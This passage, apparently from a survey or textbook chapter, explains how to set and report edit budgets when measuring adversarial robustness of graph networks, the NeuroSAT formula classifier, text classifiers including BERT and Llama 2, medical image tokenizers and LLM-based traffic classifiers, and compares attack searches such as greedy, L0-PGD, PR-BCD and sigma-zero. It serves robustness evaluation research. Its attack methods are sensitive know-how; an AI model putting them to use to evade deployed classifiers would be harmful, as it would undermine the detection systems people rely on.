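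Local limits alone also allow a large total number of edits. Bojchevski and Günnemann used Cora-ML, a graph with 2,995 nodes and 8,416 directed edges. At s = 10, the local budgets of all the nodes add up to at least 8,416 − 2,995 = 5,421 edits, or 64% of the number of edges, so an attacker who may edit every node at once could change much of the graph without breaking any local limit. Adding a global limit let Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that more nodes were robust. They could find the exact worst case under local limits, but adding a global one makes the problem NP-hard, so they computed a bound instead.

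The same issue arises with formulas. Geisler and colleagues set a global budget but no limit per clause, other than the conditions that keep the label correct. In a formula whose clauses have five literals each, the DEL attack could use 48 of its 50 edits to cut 12 clauses to a single literal. It could also delete one literal from each of 50 clauses. A limit of one edit per clause would allow only the second pattern.

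Dividing the number of edits a prediction withstands by the node's degree can let low-degree nodes dominate the average. Suppose one node has one edge, another has 20, and both predictions withstand ten edits. Their scores are 10 and 0.5, so the node with one edge accounts for almost all of the mean of 5.25. Nodes with no edges have no score, and Gosch and colleagues exclude them from this measure.

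### Charging edits by what they cost

All these limits treat edits as equally expensive. If c(e) is the cost of edit e, a cost-weighted budget requires instead that

sum of c(e) over all edits ≤ C

where C is what the attacker can afford. Setting every cost to 1 gives back an ordinary count. In a citation graph, adding a reference to one's own next paper might cost 1, and persuading another author to withdraw a reference might cost 20. With C = 20, the attacker can add 20 references or remove one. A plain budget of 20 edits would also permit 20 removals, at a real cost of 400.

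A weighted budget can describe a particular attacker much better than a count can, but the measured robustness then depends on someone's estimate of how much each edit should weigh. Bojchevski and Günnemann use a cruder version that needs only a yes-or-no judgement for each edge. They divide the possible edges into fixed ones, which the attacker can't change (in effect, edits with infinite weight), and "fragile" ones, which all count equally toward the budget.

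### What the percentage is a percentage of

Attack budgets often count insertions as a percentage of the components already present, although the attacker chooses insertions from a much larger set of absent components. A 40-variable formula has about 1,000 literals in its clauses and about 15,000 empty cells where a literal could go. A budget of 0.2% of the existing literals allows two edits. An attacker who may only delete literals has roughly 500,000 ways to choose those edits, while one who may also add literals has about 128 million, before the label rules exclude some of them.

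Geisler and colleagues gave the same 5% budget to their SAT attack, which may add and delete, and to their DEL attack, which may only delete. If NeuroSAT does worse under the SAT attack, this may be partly because that attack allows more possible edits. They measure the budget for their ADC attack in added clauses instead, and set it at 25%. For a 40-variable formula, that means about 50 new clauses containing about 250 literals, five times as many edits as DEL makes. Except where they report the two separately, they choose between DEL and ADC at random for each unsatisfiable formula, so a single accuracy figure can combine attacks of very different sizes.

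In a sparse graph, a percentage of the existing edges gives a much smaller budget than the same percentage of all possible edges. Cora-ML has almost nine million ordered pairs of nodes, and only about one in a thousand has an edge. Five per cent of the existing edges is 420 edits, while five per cent of all possible edges is about 448,000, or 53 times the number of edges in the graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that, with the same local budgets, far more nodes were provably robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them.

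In a text of n characters, an attacker can replace or delete any character or insert a new one at any of n + 1 positions. The film-review sentences in the dataset SST-2 average about 106 characters. Deleting one character from a sentence of that length can produce at most 106 different texts. Also allowing replacements and insertions, with an alphabet of 60 symbols, raises the maximum to about 13,000. In both cases the budget is one character, or 0.9% of the average text.

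### Budgets of less than one edit

A percentage rarely gives a whole number of edits, so the budget has to be rounded. Rounding makes little difference for Cora, where 5% of the edges is 263.9 and Gosch and colleagues give the budget as 263, but it can determine the result for short inputs. At 0.2%, a formula with 250 literals has a budget of half an edit. Rounding down allows no edits, while rounding up allows one, which is 0.4% of the literals. Similarly, 5% of a twelve-word sentence is 0.6 words, and rounding down would rule out edits to any sentence shorter than 20 words.

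In a hypothetical test set, half the formulas have 250 literals and half have 1,000, and the classifier's prediction flips after any single edit. At a budget of 0.2%, rounding down allows no edits to the small formulas, so accuracy under attack is 50%. Rounding up lowers it to 0% with the same classifier and stated budget.

Some attacks allow fractional edits during the search. Geisler and colleagues, for example, give each possible edit a weight between 0 and 1 while the attack looks for promising changes, but the final formula can contain only whole edits. An evaluator can avoid most of the confusion by setting budgets for short inputs as whole numbers and converting them to percentages afterwards.

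### Edit counts for text classifiers

The sentence "the plot is stale and the jokes feel older than the cast" has 12 words and 56 characters, including spaces. Changing "plot" to "plott" is one character edit, which is 1.8% of the characters, but it changes 8% of the words. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer with a single token for "plot" may split "plott" into several, so one extra letter can replace one token and add others. Replacing "stale" with "tired" is one word edit but four character edits.

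Even a percentage of characters needs a defined denominator. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) divides the edit distance by the length of the original or the edited text, whichever is longer. If an attacker adds 56 characters to the sentence above, the result is 50%, whereas dividing by the original length gives 100%. Using the longer text caps the percentage at 100%, but every inserted character also enlarges the denominator, so the percentage rises more slowly than the number of edits.

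Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how many character edits it takes to flip the predictions of several language models. Their attack, Charmer, makes one character edit at a time and stops when the prediction flips. They allowed up to 10 edits, or 20 for the longer texts in AG-News. For Llama 2 they used a faster version that tries fewer positions. They also ran TextFooler, a word-replacement attack from 2020, and counted its changes in characters. The success rate below is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack flipped, and the edit counts are averages over successful attacks.

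| Model | Dataset | Charmer success | Charmer edits | TextFooler success | TextFooler edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 100% | 1.47 | 95.2% | 17.2 |
| BERT | MNLI | 100% | 1.14 | 92.3% | 9.8 |
| BERT | QNLI | 97.7% | 1.94 | 80.6% | 23.4 |
| BERT | RTE | 97.0% | 1.55 | 79.6% | 7.4 |
| BERT | AG-News | 98.5% | 3.68 | 79.0% | 53.2 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | SST-2 | 95.5% | 2.55 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
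| Llama 2-Chat 7B | QNLI | 93.5% | 2.40 | 64.0% | 18.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | RTE | 97.1% | 1.68 | 86.4% | 8.9 |

BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 92.4% without an attack. One character edit reduced it to about 33%, and ten reduced it to zero. BERT is an old model, so these counts are weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

TextFooler's changes to the SST-2 texts are about twelve times as large as Charmer's when measured in characters, but the difference is much smaller when measured in words. If replacing a word takes five or six character edits, TextFooler changes about three words per text, while Charmer usually changes one or two. TextFooler wasn't designed to keep character edits low, so the twelvefold difference partly reflects the choice of unit.

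The averages also exclude failed attacks. On QNLI, an older character-level attack succeeded against BERT only 17.7% of the time, with an average of 1.57 edits. Charmer's average is higher, at 1.94, because it also flips the harder examples, which take more edits. Comparing only the averages would misleadingly suggest that the much weaker attack had found smaller minimum edit counts.

The unit also affects which defence looks best. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with examples attacked by either single-character edits or a word-level attack. The accuracies under attack below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's average attack success rates.

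| Training | No attack | One character edit | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 33% | 4% |
| With character attacks | 87.2% | 69% | 4% |
| With word attacks | 80.9% | 26% | 23% |

Training against character edits did not improve accuracy under TextFooler, and training against word attacks made the model slightly worse on single-character edits. A defender who measured robustness in only one unit would miss this.

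The same researchers also tested a local limit for text, one edit per word. It was one of five restrictions that earlier work had placed on attackers when testing typo correctors. The others barred edits to the first letter, the last letter and any word of fewer than four characters, and allowed only lowercase English letters. The one-edit-per-word limit reduced the attack's success far less than the lowercase rule did. With all five restrictions in force, Charmer flipped 70.3% of correct predictions by a BERT model behind a typo corrector. Dropping the per-word limit raised this to 74.1%, while dropping the lowercase rule raised it to 99.2%. For a second defence, which groups similar spellings together, the success rate was 0.96% with all five restrictions, 5.46% without the per-word limit and 98.09% without the lowercase rule.

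### When every token changes and the answer stays right

Counting changed components can fail completely when the components are codes that another model computes. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) studied systems that convert a medical image into a sequence of tokens. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, and most of the systems they tested then match each vector to the nearest entry in a learned list. A small change to the pixels moves the vectors, and a token changes when a different entry becomes the nearest.

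They compared two attacks that need no diagnostic labels. One pushes each vector over the boundary to another entry and then as far beyond it as possible. The other uses an objective that does not reward pushing further once the token has flipped. They tested both on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, using 99 image-question pairs that it answered correctly without an attack. The questions asked for the type of scan or the part of the body. Displacement is the distance the attack moves the vectors.

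| Attack | Pixel limit | Tokens flipped | Displacement | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pushing | 2/255 | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% |
| Keeps pushing | 4/255 | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% |
| Keeps pushing | 8/255 | 100% | 71.3 | 1% |
| Stops at the flip | 2/255 | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| Stops at the flip | 4/255 | 99.9% | 32.2 | 97% |
| Stops at the flip | 8/255 | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |

When nearly every token was flipped, the share of correct answers ranged from 1% to 98%. Random pixel noise at the largest limit flipped 74.6% of the tokens, but 98% of the answers stayed correct. A flip shows only that the nearest entry has changed, and the new entry may be very similar to the old one. Counting edited words has the same limitation, since replacing "film" with either "movie" or "fridge" counts as one edit.

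The experiment covers one question-answering model and 20 images from each of three datasets, but the difference between the two attacks is too large to attribute to the small sample. Displacement explains the results better than the flip count does, though it isn't a universal unit either. With another tokenizer, LlamaGen VQ-16, the stronger attack doubled the average displacement from 36 to 75, yet the AUC of a classifier reading the tokens (the probability that it ranks a diseased image above a healthy one) fell only from 0.864 to 0.836. Displacement scales also differ between tokenizers, so the numbers are comparable only within one tokenizer.

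### One limit for flags and byte counts

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) tests language models that read a description of a network connection and decide whether it is an attack. The description lists features such as the duration, the number of bytes sent and whether a particular flag is set. Li rescales every feature so that its range in the training data runs from 0 to 1, then lets the attacker move each controllable feature by up to ε.

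At ε = 0.05, a byte count with a range of 100,000 can change by 5,000 bytes. A flag that is either 0 or 1 can change by 0.05, and a packet count that ranges from 0 to 10 can change by half a packet, though neither change is possible in a real connection. The ranges come from the extremes of the training data, so if most connections send under 1,000 bytes and one sends 100,000, the 5% budget allows a change more than five times what most connections send.

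The limit also applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can change all the controllable ones at once. Li freezes the features that the attacker can't set directly, such as the number of bytes the other computer sends back. This leaves 20 of 41 features controllable in the NSL-KDD dataset and 14 of 25 in CIC-IDS-2018, so an attack could edit about half the input at any value of ε.

Li measured the effect of impossible fractional values by rounding 17 whole-number features in NSL-KDD after the attack. Rounding made no measurable difference to the success rate at ε = 0.01, but reduced it by 3.6% at ε = 0.05 and by 22–26% at ε = 0.15 and above. Results at the larger budgets therefore overstate what an attacker could do with real traffic.

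On NSL-KDD, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.50 increased the average success rate against the language models only from 27.4% to 28.9%. Attacks may succeed at the smallest budget because 1% of a wide range is already a substantial change, such as 1,000 bytes on a range of 100,000. The rounding test suggests that fractional values don't explain these successes.

Real traffic features also depend on one another. Sending more bytes in the same number of packets raises the average packet length, but Li's attack can change one of these features without the other. An evaluator could avoid such contradictions by counting the attacker's actions, such as extra packets sent, and recalculating all the features after each action.

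## Searching for the most damaging edits

A formula with 25 variables and 150 clauses has 7,500 positions where an attacker could add or delete a literal, one for each of the 50 possible literals in each clause. That gives about 28 million pairs of edits. At 10,000 runs of the classifier a second, testing every pair takes 47 minutes, and testing every set of four takes more than 400 years. If the clauses average five literals, a 5% budget allows 37 edits, which is far too many to search exhaustively.

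Attackers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of edits, so the edit count they find is an upper bound on the minimum needed to flip the classifier. A poor search may find nine edits where two would have been enough.

### Adding one edit at a time

Greedy search tries every permitted single edit, keeps the one that lowers the classification margin most, and repeats from the edited input until the prediction flips or the budget runs out. Choosing 37 edits to the formula above takes about 277,000 classifier runs, or 28 seconds at the same speed. One search also covers all smaller budgets, since its first ten edits, for example, are the greedy attack for a budget of ten.

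Versions that need less computation avoid testing each edit on the full network. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) computes the gradient once and flips the edges with the greatest estimated damage. Nettack scores each edit on a simplified version of the network.

Greedy search can miss edits that only work together. Suppose there are three possible edits, A, B and C, and the budget is two. Let a, b and c equal 1 if the attacker makes the corresponding edit and 0 otherwise, and suppose the margin is:

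margin = 1 − 0.4a − 0.1b − 0.1c − bc

The last term could come from a unit in the network that responds only when two particular literals are both present.

| Edits | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B, or C | 0.9 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | −0.2 |
| All three | −0.6 |

Greedy search picks A first because A lowers the margin most on its own. Adding B or C then lowers the margin only to 0.5, so the attack fails within the two-edit budget. A third edit flips the prediction, and an evaluator would record an edit count of three, although B and C together flip it with two.

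### Letting an edit be partly made

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that considers all possible edits together instead of committing to one at a time. The method, usually called L₀-PGD (projected gradient descent with a limit on the number of changes), gives every possible edit a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 for a new edge means that the network receives 30% of the message the full edge would carry. The margin then varies smoothly with these values, so the attacker can use its gradient to adjust them all at once.

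After each adjustment, the values may add up to more than the budget. The projection step subtracts the same number μ from every value and cuts the results off at 0 and 1, with μ chosen to make the total equal Δ. If the total is within the budget after the cut-off alone, μ is zero. Once the adjustments are finished, the attacker treats each value as the probability of making that edit, draws several random sets, and keeps the most damaging one that fits the budget. For a single input, the procedure is:

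```
s = 0 for every possible edit
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of the margin with respect to s
    s = s - (step size) * g
    s = project(s, budget)

best = no edits
repeat K times:
    draw a set, including edit i with probability s[i]
    if the set fits the budget and gives a lower margin than best:
        best = this set
return best
```

In the three-edit example, with a step size of 1 and a budget of 2, the values for A, B and C after two steps are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. The gradient for A is always −0.4. For B it is −0.1 − c, which is now −0.4, and C has the same gradient by symmetry. The third step therefore adds 0.4 to each value, giving 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7. These add up to 2.6, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and leaves 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5.

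| Step | A | B | C | Margin at these values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

At first, A gets the largest share of the budget, as in greedy search. But as the shares of B and C grow, each makes the other more effective, and by step 8 the two use the whole budget.

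Stopping after step 3 would have missed the pair, because A then has probability 1 and every random set includes it. The best of these sets of whole edits within the budget has a margin of 0.5, while the margin at the fractional values was 0.25. This difference is called the relaxation gap, and it can make an attack look better during the search than it turns out to be.

L₀-PGD can also fail to find the pair. If B and C had no effect on their own, both of their gradients would be zero at the start, so their values would never change. Restarting from random values solves the problem in this example.

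Xu and colleagues tested their method on two citation graphs, with a budget of 5% of the edges, 200 steps and 20 random sets. On Cora, the network misclassified 18.2% of the test nodes before any attack, 25.2% after a greedy attack and 28.0% after L₀-PGD. On Citeseer, the figures were 28.9%, 34.6% and 36.0%. To adapt the search to formulas, Geisler and colleagues followed each projection by cancelling any change that their edit rules forbid.

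### Searching a large graph in blocks

L₀-PGD stores a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. An attack on PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, uses around 20 GB of memory. For a graph of 111 million papers, the table of connections alone would take 49 petabytes.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, solved this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on one random block of possible edits at a time. In each round, it takes one gradient step and one projection within the block, then keeps the edits with positive values and replaces those at zero with new random ones. If more than half of the values are positive, it also replaces the edits with the lowest positive values, so that at least half of the block is new. After a set number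 of rounds, it stops replacing edits, fine-tunes the remaining values and draws random sets as before.

Memory use now depends on the size of the block instead of the number of node pairs. On small graphs, PR-BCD with a wide range of block sizes was about as strong as the full search. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although running more rounds could make up for a small block. On a product graph with 2.4 million nodes, changing roughly 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a network that ignores the edges.

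The same paper shows that a search can fail because it maximises the wrong loss. When an attack targets a whole graph, all the nodes share one budget. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, averaged over the nodes. With two classes, lowering that probability from 55% to 45% flips a node's prediction but raises its loss by only 0.2. Lowering it from 10% to 1% raises the loss by 2.3, even though the node was already misclassified. On PubMed, an attack using cross-entropy used much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified.

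Geisler and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with losses that favour nodes close to the decision boundary. One counts only nodes that are still correctly classified. With a greedy gradient attack, it reduced accuracy twice as much as cross-entropy did. For L₀-PGD and PR-BCD, they used a different loss, which levels off once a node is clearly misclassified.

With these losses, L₀-PGD no longer had a clear advantage over greedy search. On the citation graph Cora-ML, with a 10% budget, L₀-PGD reduced an ordinary graph network's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, while PR-BCD reduced it to 64.5% and a greedy version of the block search reduced it to 62.2%. Since neither approach always does more damage, an evaluator should run both and keep the more damaging result.

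### Searching without gradients

Some classifiers have no usable gradient, for example because they round numbers or apply hard rules, and a black-box attacker can't compute gradients for any classifier. Greedy search still works if the attacker can run the classifier on every candidate edit and see its scores. Mujkanovic and colleagues used this kind of search to attack single nodes, and it was usually stronger than the gradient attacks.

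When there are too many candidates to test, the attacker can use random search. The search starts with a random set of edits that fits the budget, then repeatedly swaps a few and keeps each swap that lowers the margin. This is much stronger than making random edits because the classifier's outputs determine which swaps the attacker keeps.

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) compared several searches on an image classifier trained to resist attacks. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker could change 24 of them. A random search called Sparse-RS left 72.5% of the images misclassified. PGD-ℓ₀, a gradient search for images and not the graph method above, left 38.2% misclassified. The best gradient search reached 77.1%, so gradients were useful on this classifier, but PGD-ℓ₀ used them poorly.

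### Searching for the smallest successful set

A fixed-budget search has to run many times to find the budget at which a prediction flips, whereas a minimum-edit search adjusts the budget as it runs. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, MiBTack. It takes a projected gradient step within the current budget and checks whether the resulting whole edits flip the prediction. It then lowers the budget by at least one edit if they do, or raises it by at least one if they don't. The search therefore moves back and forth around the point where the attack starts to succeed.

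They applied MiBTack to 250 test nodes in each of four graphs, and also replaced its gradient search with a greedy one. Both versions misclassified every node, but the greedy version needed more edits:

| Graph | Total edits, MiBTack | Total edits, greedy version |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 330 | 385 |
| Citeseer | 444 | 484 |
| Polblogs | 1,961 | 2,038 |
| PubMed | 348 | 357 |

The greedy version overstated the edit counts by 17% on Cora but by less than 3% on PubMed. On Cora, MiBTack needed an average of only 1.3 edits per node, so most predictions must flip after a single edit, and a better search could reduce the count only a little.

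For images, Cinà and colleagues' attack, σ-zero, includes the number of changes in the quantity it minimises. An exact count has no useful gradient, so they approximate it with a smooth formula, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the image:

approximate count = sum over i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of an edit, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack also cancels any change smaller than a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified, which removes more changes, and lowers it when the classifier is right again.

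The next table shows how much the measured edit count depends on the search. It compares several of these searches on the image classifier from the Sparse-RS comparison, with 1,000 steps each. The median is the number of changed values needed for a typical image.

| Search | Images misclassified, no limit on changes | Median values changed |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 56.4% | 3,072 |
| EAD | 100% | 90 |
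| PDPGD | 100% | 63 |
| FMN | 100% | 26 |
| VFGA | 99.9% | 24 |
| BB, started from a misclassified image | 100% | 16 |
| σ-zero | 100% | 11 |

An evaluator who used only EAD would report a median eight times as high as σ-zero's. Part of the gap arises because SparseFool and EAD were designed to minimize the total size of the changes rather than their number. The true median may also be below 11, since σ-zero isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of changes. σ-zero's smooth count relies on pixel values that can change by any amount, so using it on formulas would require fractional edits, as in L₀-PGD.

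### Attacks adapted to the defence

A search that works well on an ordinary classifier may fail against a defended one, even when damaging edits exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined how much of the reported robustness of graph networks came from such failures. They surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an attack designed for that defence. Researchers usually attacked an undefended network and reused the same edits on the defended one.

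Before running any experiments, the researchers chose seven popular defences that covered the main strategies. They then built adaptive attacks, which take the whole defence into account. They used the citation graphs Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of the data, and tested attacks both before and after training. Attacks on the whole graph could change up to 15% of the edges, while attacks on single nodes had a budget of up to twice the node's degree. To make the tests fair, the researchers also tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on unedited graphs.

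Jaccard-GCN, the simplest defence to break, deletes edges between nodes with very different features because earlier attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows this can choose only edges that pass the filter. Building a first working attack took about half an hour.

Mujkanovic and colleagues took three days to attack SVD-GCN, a defence that replaces the graph's table of connections with a simplified version keeping only the broadest patterns. The simplification removes most of the edges that Nettack adds, but it also makes the gradients unstable. During the search, they therefore replaced it with a formula that estimates how much of each new edge would survive, and then tested the resulting edits on the complete defence. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 24%.

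Adaptive attacks reduced robustness, measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, by an average of 40% across the seven defences. For attacks on the whole graph, the measure included only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, since a defender whose accuracy falls below that level would do better to discard the graph. Almost half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned ordinary graph network. Two defences, GRAND and one based on robust averaging, kept some of their advantage in certain settings, though less than their developers had reported.

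The robust-averaging defence had already been tested by its developers with attacks aimed directly at it, but Mujkanovic and colleagues still found stronger ones. An attack can be adapted to a defence more or less well, so the 40% is a lower bound on how far the original results overstated robustness.

Later work supports the main finding. When Zhang and colleagues tested Jaccard-GCN on Cora with edits chosen against an undefended network, the defence classified about 70% of the target nodes correctly. When they searched only among edges that would pass its filter, accuracy fell to nearly zero with only slightly more edits. Searches against undefended networks are also still improving. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Prob-PGD, an attack that chooses the edges expected to cause the largest change in the network's internal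 vectors, given how node features usually vary together. It reduced accuracy by more than the existing attacks in the paper's comparison.

### Signs of a failed search

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) list six warning signs that software can check automatically. They designed these checks for gradient attacks, mostly on images, but the checks also suit L₀-PGD because it searches over continuous values.

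| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or produces an error | Part of the classifier has no usable derivative | Use a smooth substitute for that part during the search |
| Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more | The classifier is random or its gradients are noisy | Average over many runs |
| The search finds a successful attack but returns a failed one | Programming error | Return the best attack found |
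| The loss still improves by 1% or more over the last ten steps | Too few steps, or a poor step size | Run longer or change the step size |
| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real classifier | The search leaves out part of the defence | Include the whole defence |
| The attack fails with an unlimited budget | The search is stuck where the loss is flat | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the programming error in implementations of a standard attack from the four most widely used Python libraries for this work.

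The evaluator can also check the search by comparing attack success across budgets. A larger budget permits every edit that a smaller one does, so if measured success falls as the budget grows, the search must have missed edits that work. A flat curve is weaker evidence of failure, because there may be no inputs whose minimum edit count lies in that range. But if many predictions are still correct and a much larger budget hardly changes the result, the evaluator should try a stronger search. Li's attacks on network-traffic classifiers fit this pattern, since their success barely rose with the budget.

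Mujkanovic and colleagues carry successful attacks forward from smaller budgets to larger ones. This is a sound way to report results, but it hides any drop in success as the budget grows. Such a drop is a warning sign, so an evaluator has to check for it before carrying attacks forward.

If a gradient search does worse than random search, as PGD-ℓ₀ did against Sparse-RS, its gradients are probably not providing useful information. The comparison is fair only if both searches have the same edit budget, the same permitted edits and similar computing time.

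The unlimited-budget test needs more care with structured inputs, because a rule restricting the edits can mean that no successful attack exists. Pintor and colleagues reason that an attacker with no limit can turn an image into any other image, including one from another class, so a successful attack must exist. The DEL rule, by contrast, allows only deletions that leave a literal in every clause. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable under these deletions, so a perfect classifier never changes its answer. Neither does a useless classifier that always answers "unsatisfiable". The formula (v₁) ∧ (¬v₁) permits no deletions, so the attack fails on it whatever the classifier does. Edge edits also cannot flip the prediction of a node classifier that looks only at the node's own features.

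In these cases, an evaluator can test the search separately from the rule, for example by temporarily lifting the rule and requiring the search only to change the prediction, whether or not the new answer is right. If the classifier is known to give the other answer for some formula of the same size, an unlimited search should succeed, so a failure suggests a problem with the search.

An evaluator can also test the search on inputs small enough to check completely. An unsatisfiable formula with four clauses of two literals each has only 81 versions under DEL, because each clause can keep both literals or either one. The evaluator can run the classifier on all 81, find the true minimum edit count and see whether the search finds it too.

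## Measuring accuracy against budget: learned solvers for formulas and routes

Geisler and colleagues combined the sound edit rules with the L₀-PGD search to attack NeuroSAT, in work presented at ICLR in 2022. They measured how far the network's accuracy fell at different budgets and ran similar tests on learned route planners. NeuroSAT was never competitive with ordinary SAT solvers, so the results are weak evidence of how well computers could solve formulas, even then. But the experiment has every part a budget measurement needs, including correct labels for all the edited inputs.

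### How NeuroSAT arrives at an answer

Selsam and colleagues represent every literal and every clause by a vector of 128 numbers. All the literals start with the same vector and all the clauses start with another, so at first literals differ from one another only in their connections, as do clauses. In each round, every clause first adds up the messages from its literals and updates its vector. Every literal then adds up the messages from the clauses that contain it and updates its own vector, also using the vector of its negation.

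If L holds the literal vectors, C the clause vectors and M the formula's table of zeros and ones, a simplified version of one round is:

C ← update(C, Mᵀ · message(L))

L ← update(L, flip(L), M · message(C))

Here "flip" swaps each literal's vector with that of its negation. Small neural networks with learned parameters compute the messages and updates. After 26 rounds, another small network turns each literal's vector into a vote, and the model classifies the formula as satisfiable if the average vote is positive.

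Both stages use the table M, so deleting a literal from a clause removes two messages in every round, or 52 in total. In a 40-variable formula, each literal occurs in about 12 clauses on average, so the effect spreads quickly. It reaches the other literals of the clause in the first round, most of the formula in the second and nearly all of it in the third. A small difference can then grow or fade over more than 20 remaining rounds.

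Selsam and colleagues trained the network on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables, giving it only the correct label for each. They found that on a satisfiable formula, nearly all the literals at first vote weakly for "unsatisfiable". A few switch, but too few to change the average. Then, within a few rounds, all the votes shift strongly to "satisfiable". By then the literal vectors have usually separated into two groups, and setting one group to true and the other to false gives a solution. This method solved 70% of the satisfiable 40-variable formulas, almost as many as the 73% that the network labelled correctly.

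On an unsatisfiable formula, the sudden change almost never happens, and the votes stay weakly negative for as long as the network runs. "Unsatisfiable" is in effect NeuroSAT's default output, which it produced for 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and for the 27% of satisfiable ones on which it hadn't reached a solution.

### What 5% of the literals did

Geisler and colleagues trained their own copy of NeuroSAT on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. For satisfiable formulas, they used the rule that keeps one known solution valid. L₀-PGD adjusted the fractional edits for 500 steps, then drew 20 random sets of whole edits from the result. The main budget was 5% of the literals.

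| Edits to satisfiable formulas, 5% budget | Accuracy | Share of the original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | – |
| Random | 74% | 6% |
| Chosen with one gradient step | 26% | 67% |
| Full L₀-PGD attack | under 20% | over 74% |

The first of the 500 gradient steps caused most of the drop in accuracy, which was enough to show that the network was fragile. The gradient at the original formula already identified many of the literals that mattered. The other 499 steps may still have been worthwhile, since they found edits that flipped the network's prediction on some formulas where the first step had failed.

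In a well-known result, accuracy also fell below 50% when the attacker could change only 0.2% of the literals. The solver had already misclassified 21% of the satisfiable formulas before the attack, so flipping slightly more than 37% of the correct predictions was enough to bring accuracy from 79% to just under 50%. The median minimum edit count among formulas classified correctly before the attack could therefore be above the 0.2% budget.

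A more accurate copy of NeuroSAT might have stayed above 50% accuracy at the 0.2% budget. Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, a benchmark of neural networks for SAT, retrained NeuroSAT with carefully tuned settings and reached 96% accuracy on formulas of 10 to 40 variables. Half of their test formulas were satisfiable, so accuracy on those must have been at least 92%. If an attack at the 0.2% budget flipped 37% of the correct predictions of a network with 92% accuracy, its accuracy would drop to about 58%. Better training might also raise or lower the share of predictions that flip.

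The attack also produces incorrect "unsatisfiable" answers, which are harder for a user to notice than incorrect "satisfiable" ones. When NeuroSAT answers "satisfiable", the user can usually extract an assignment and check it against every clause. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to check, so a user who needed to be sure would have to run an ordinary solver on every formula with that answer, which removes much of the reason for using the network.

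Running the network for longer might undo some of these errors. Selsam and colleagues found that NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas in 26 rounds, but 25% when run for four times as many rounds. Editing a formula may also only delay the solution. The number of rounds is therefore part of the classifier, and an edit count measured at 26 rounds may not hold at 100. But an attacker who knew about the extra rounds could include them in the search, so a fair test would have to repeat the attack on the network with the extra rounds.

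### How many literals were in the budget

The number of literals behind these percentages can be estimated from the random generator of the training data. Selsam and colleagues draw the length of each clause as

1 + Bernoulli(0.7) + Geo(0.4)

The Bernoulli term is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. The geometric term is the number of attempts needed to get one success when each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, which averages 1/0.4 = 2.5. A clause therefore has 1 + 0.7 + 2.5 = 4.2 literals on average, which matches the paper's description of "a little over 4".

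Li and colleagues report that formulas of 10 to 40 variables from this generator average 25 variables and 148 clauses. Their next larger set averages 118 variables and 647 clauses. The estimates below take the clause counts at 10 and 40 variables from a straight line through these two points and multiply each count by 4.2.

| Variables | Clauses (estimate) | Literals (estimate) | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
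|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 290 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 14 |
| 25 | 148 | 620 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 31 |
| 40 | 228 | 960 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 48 |

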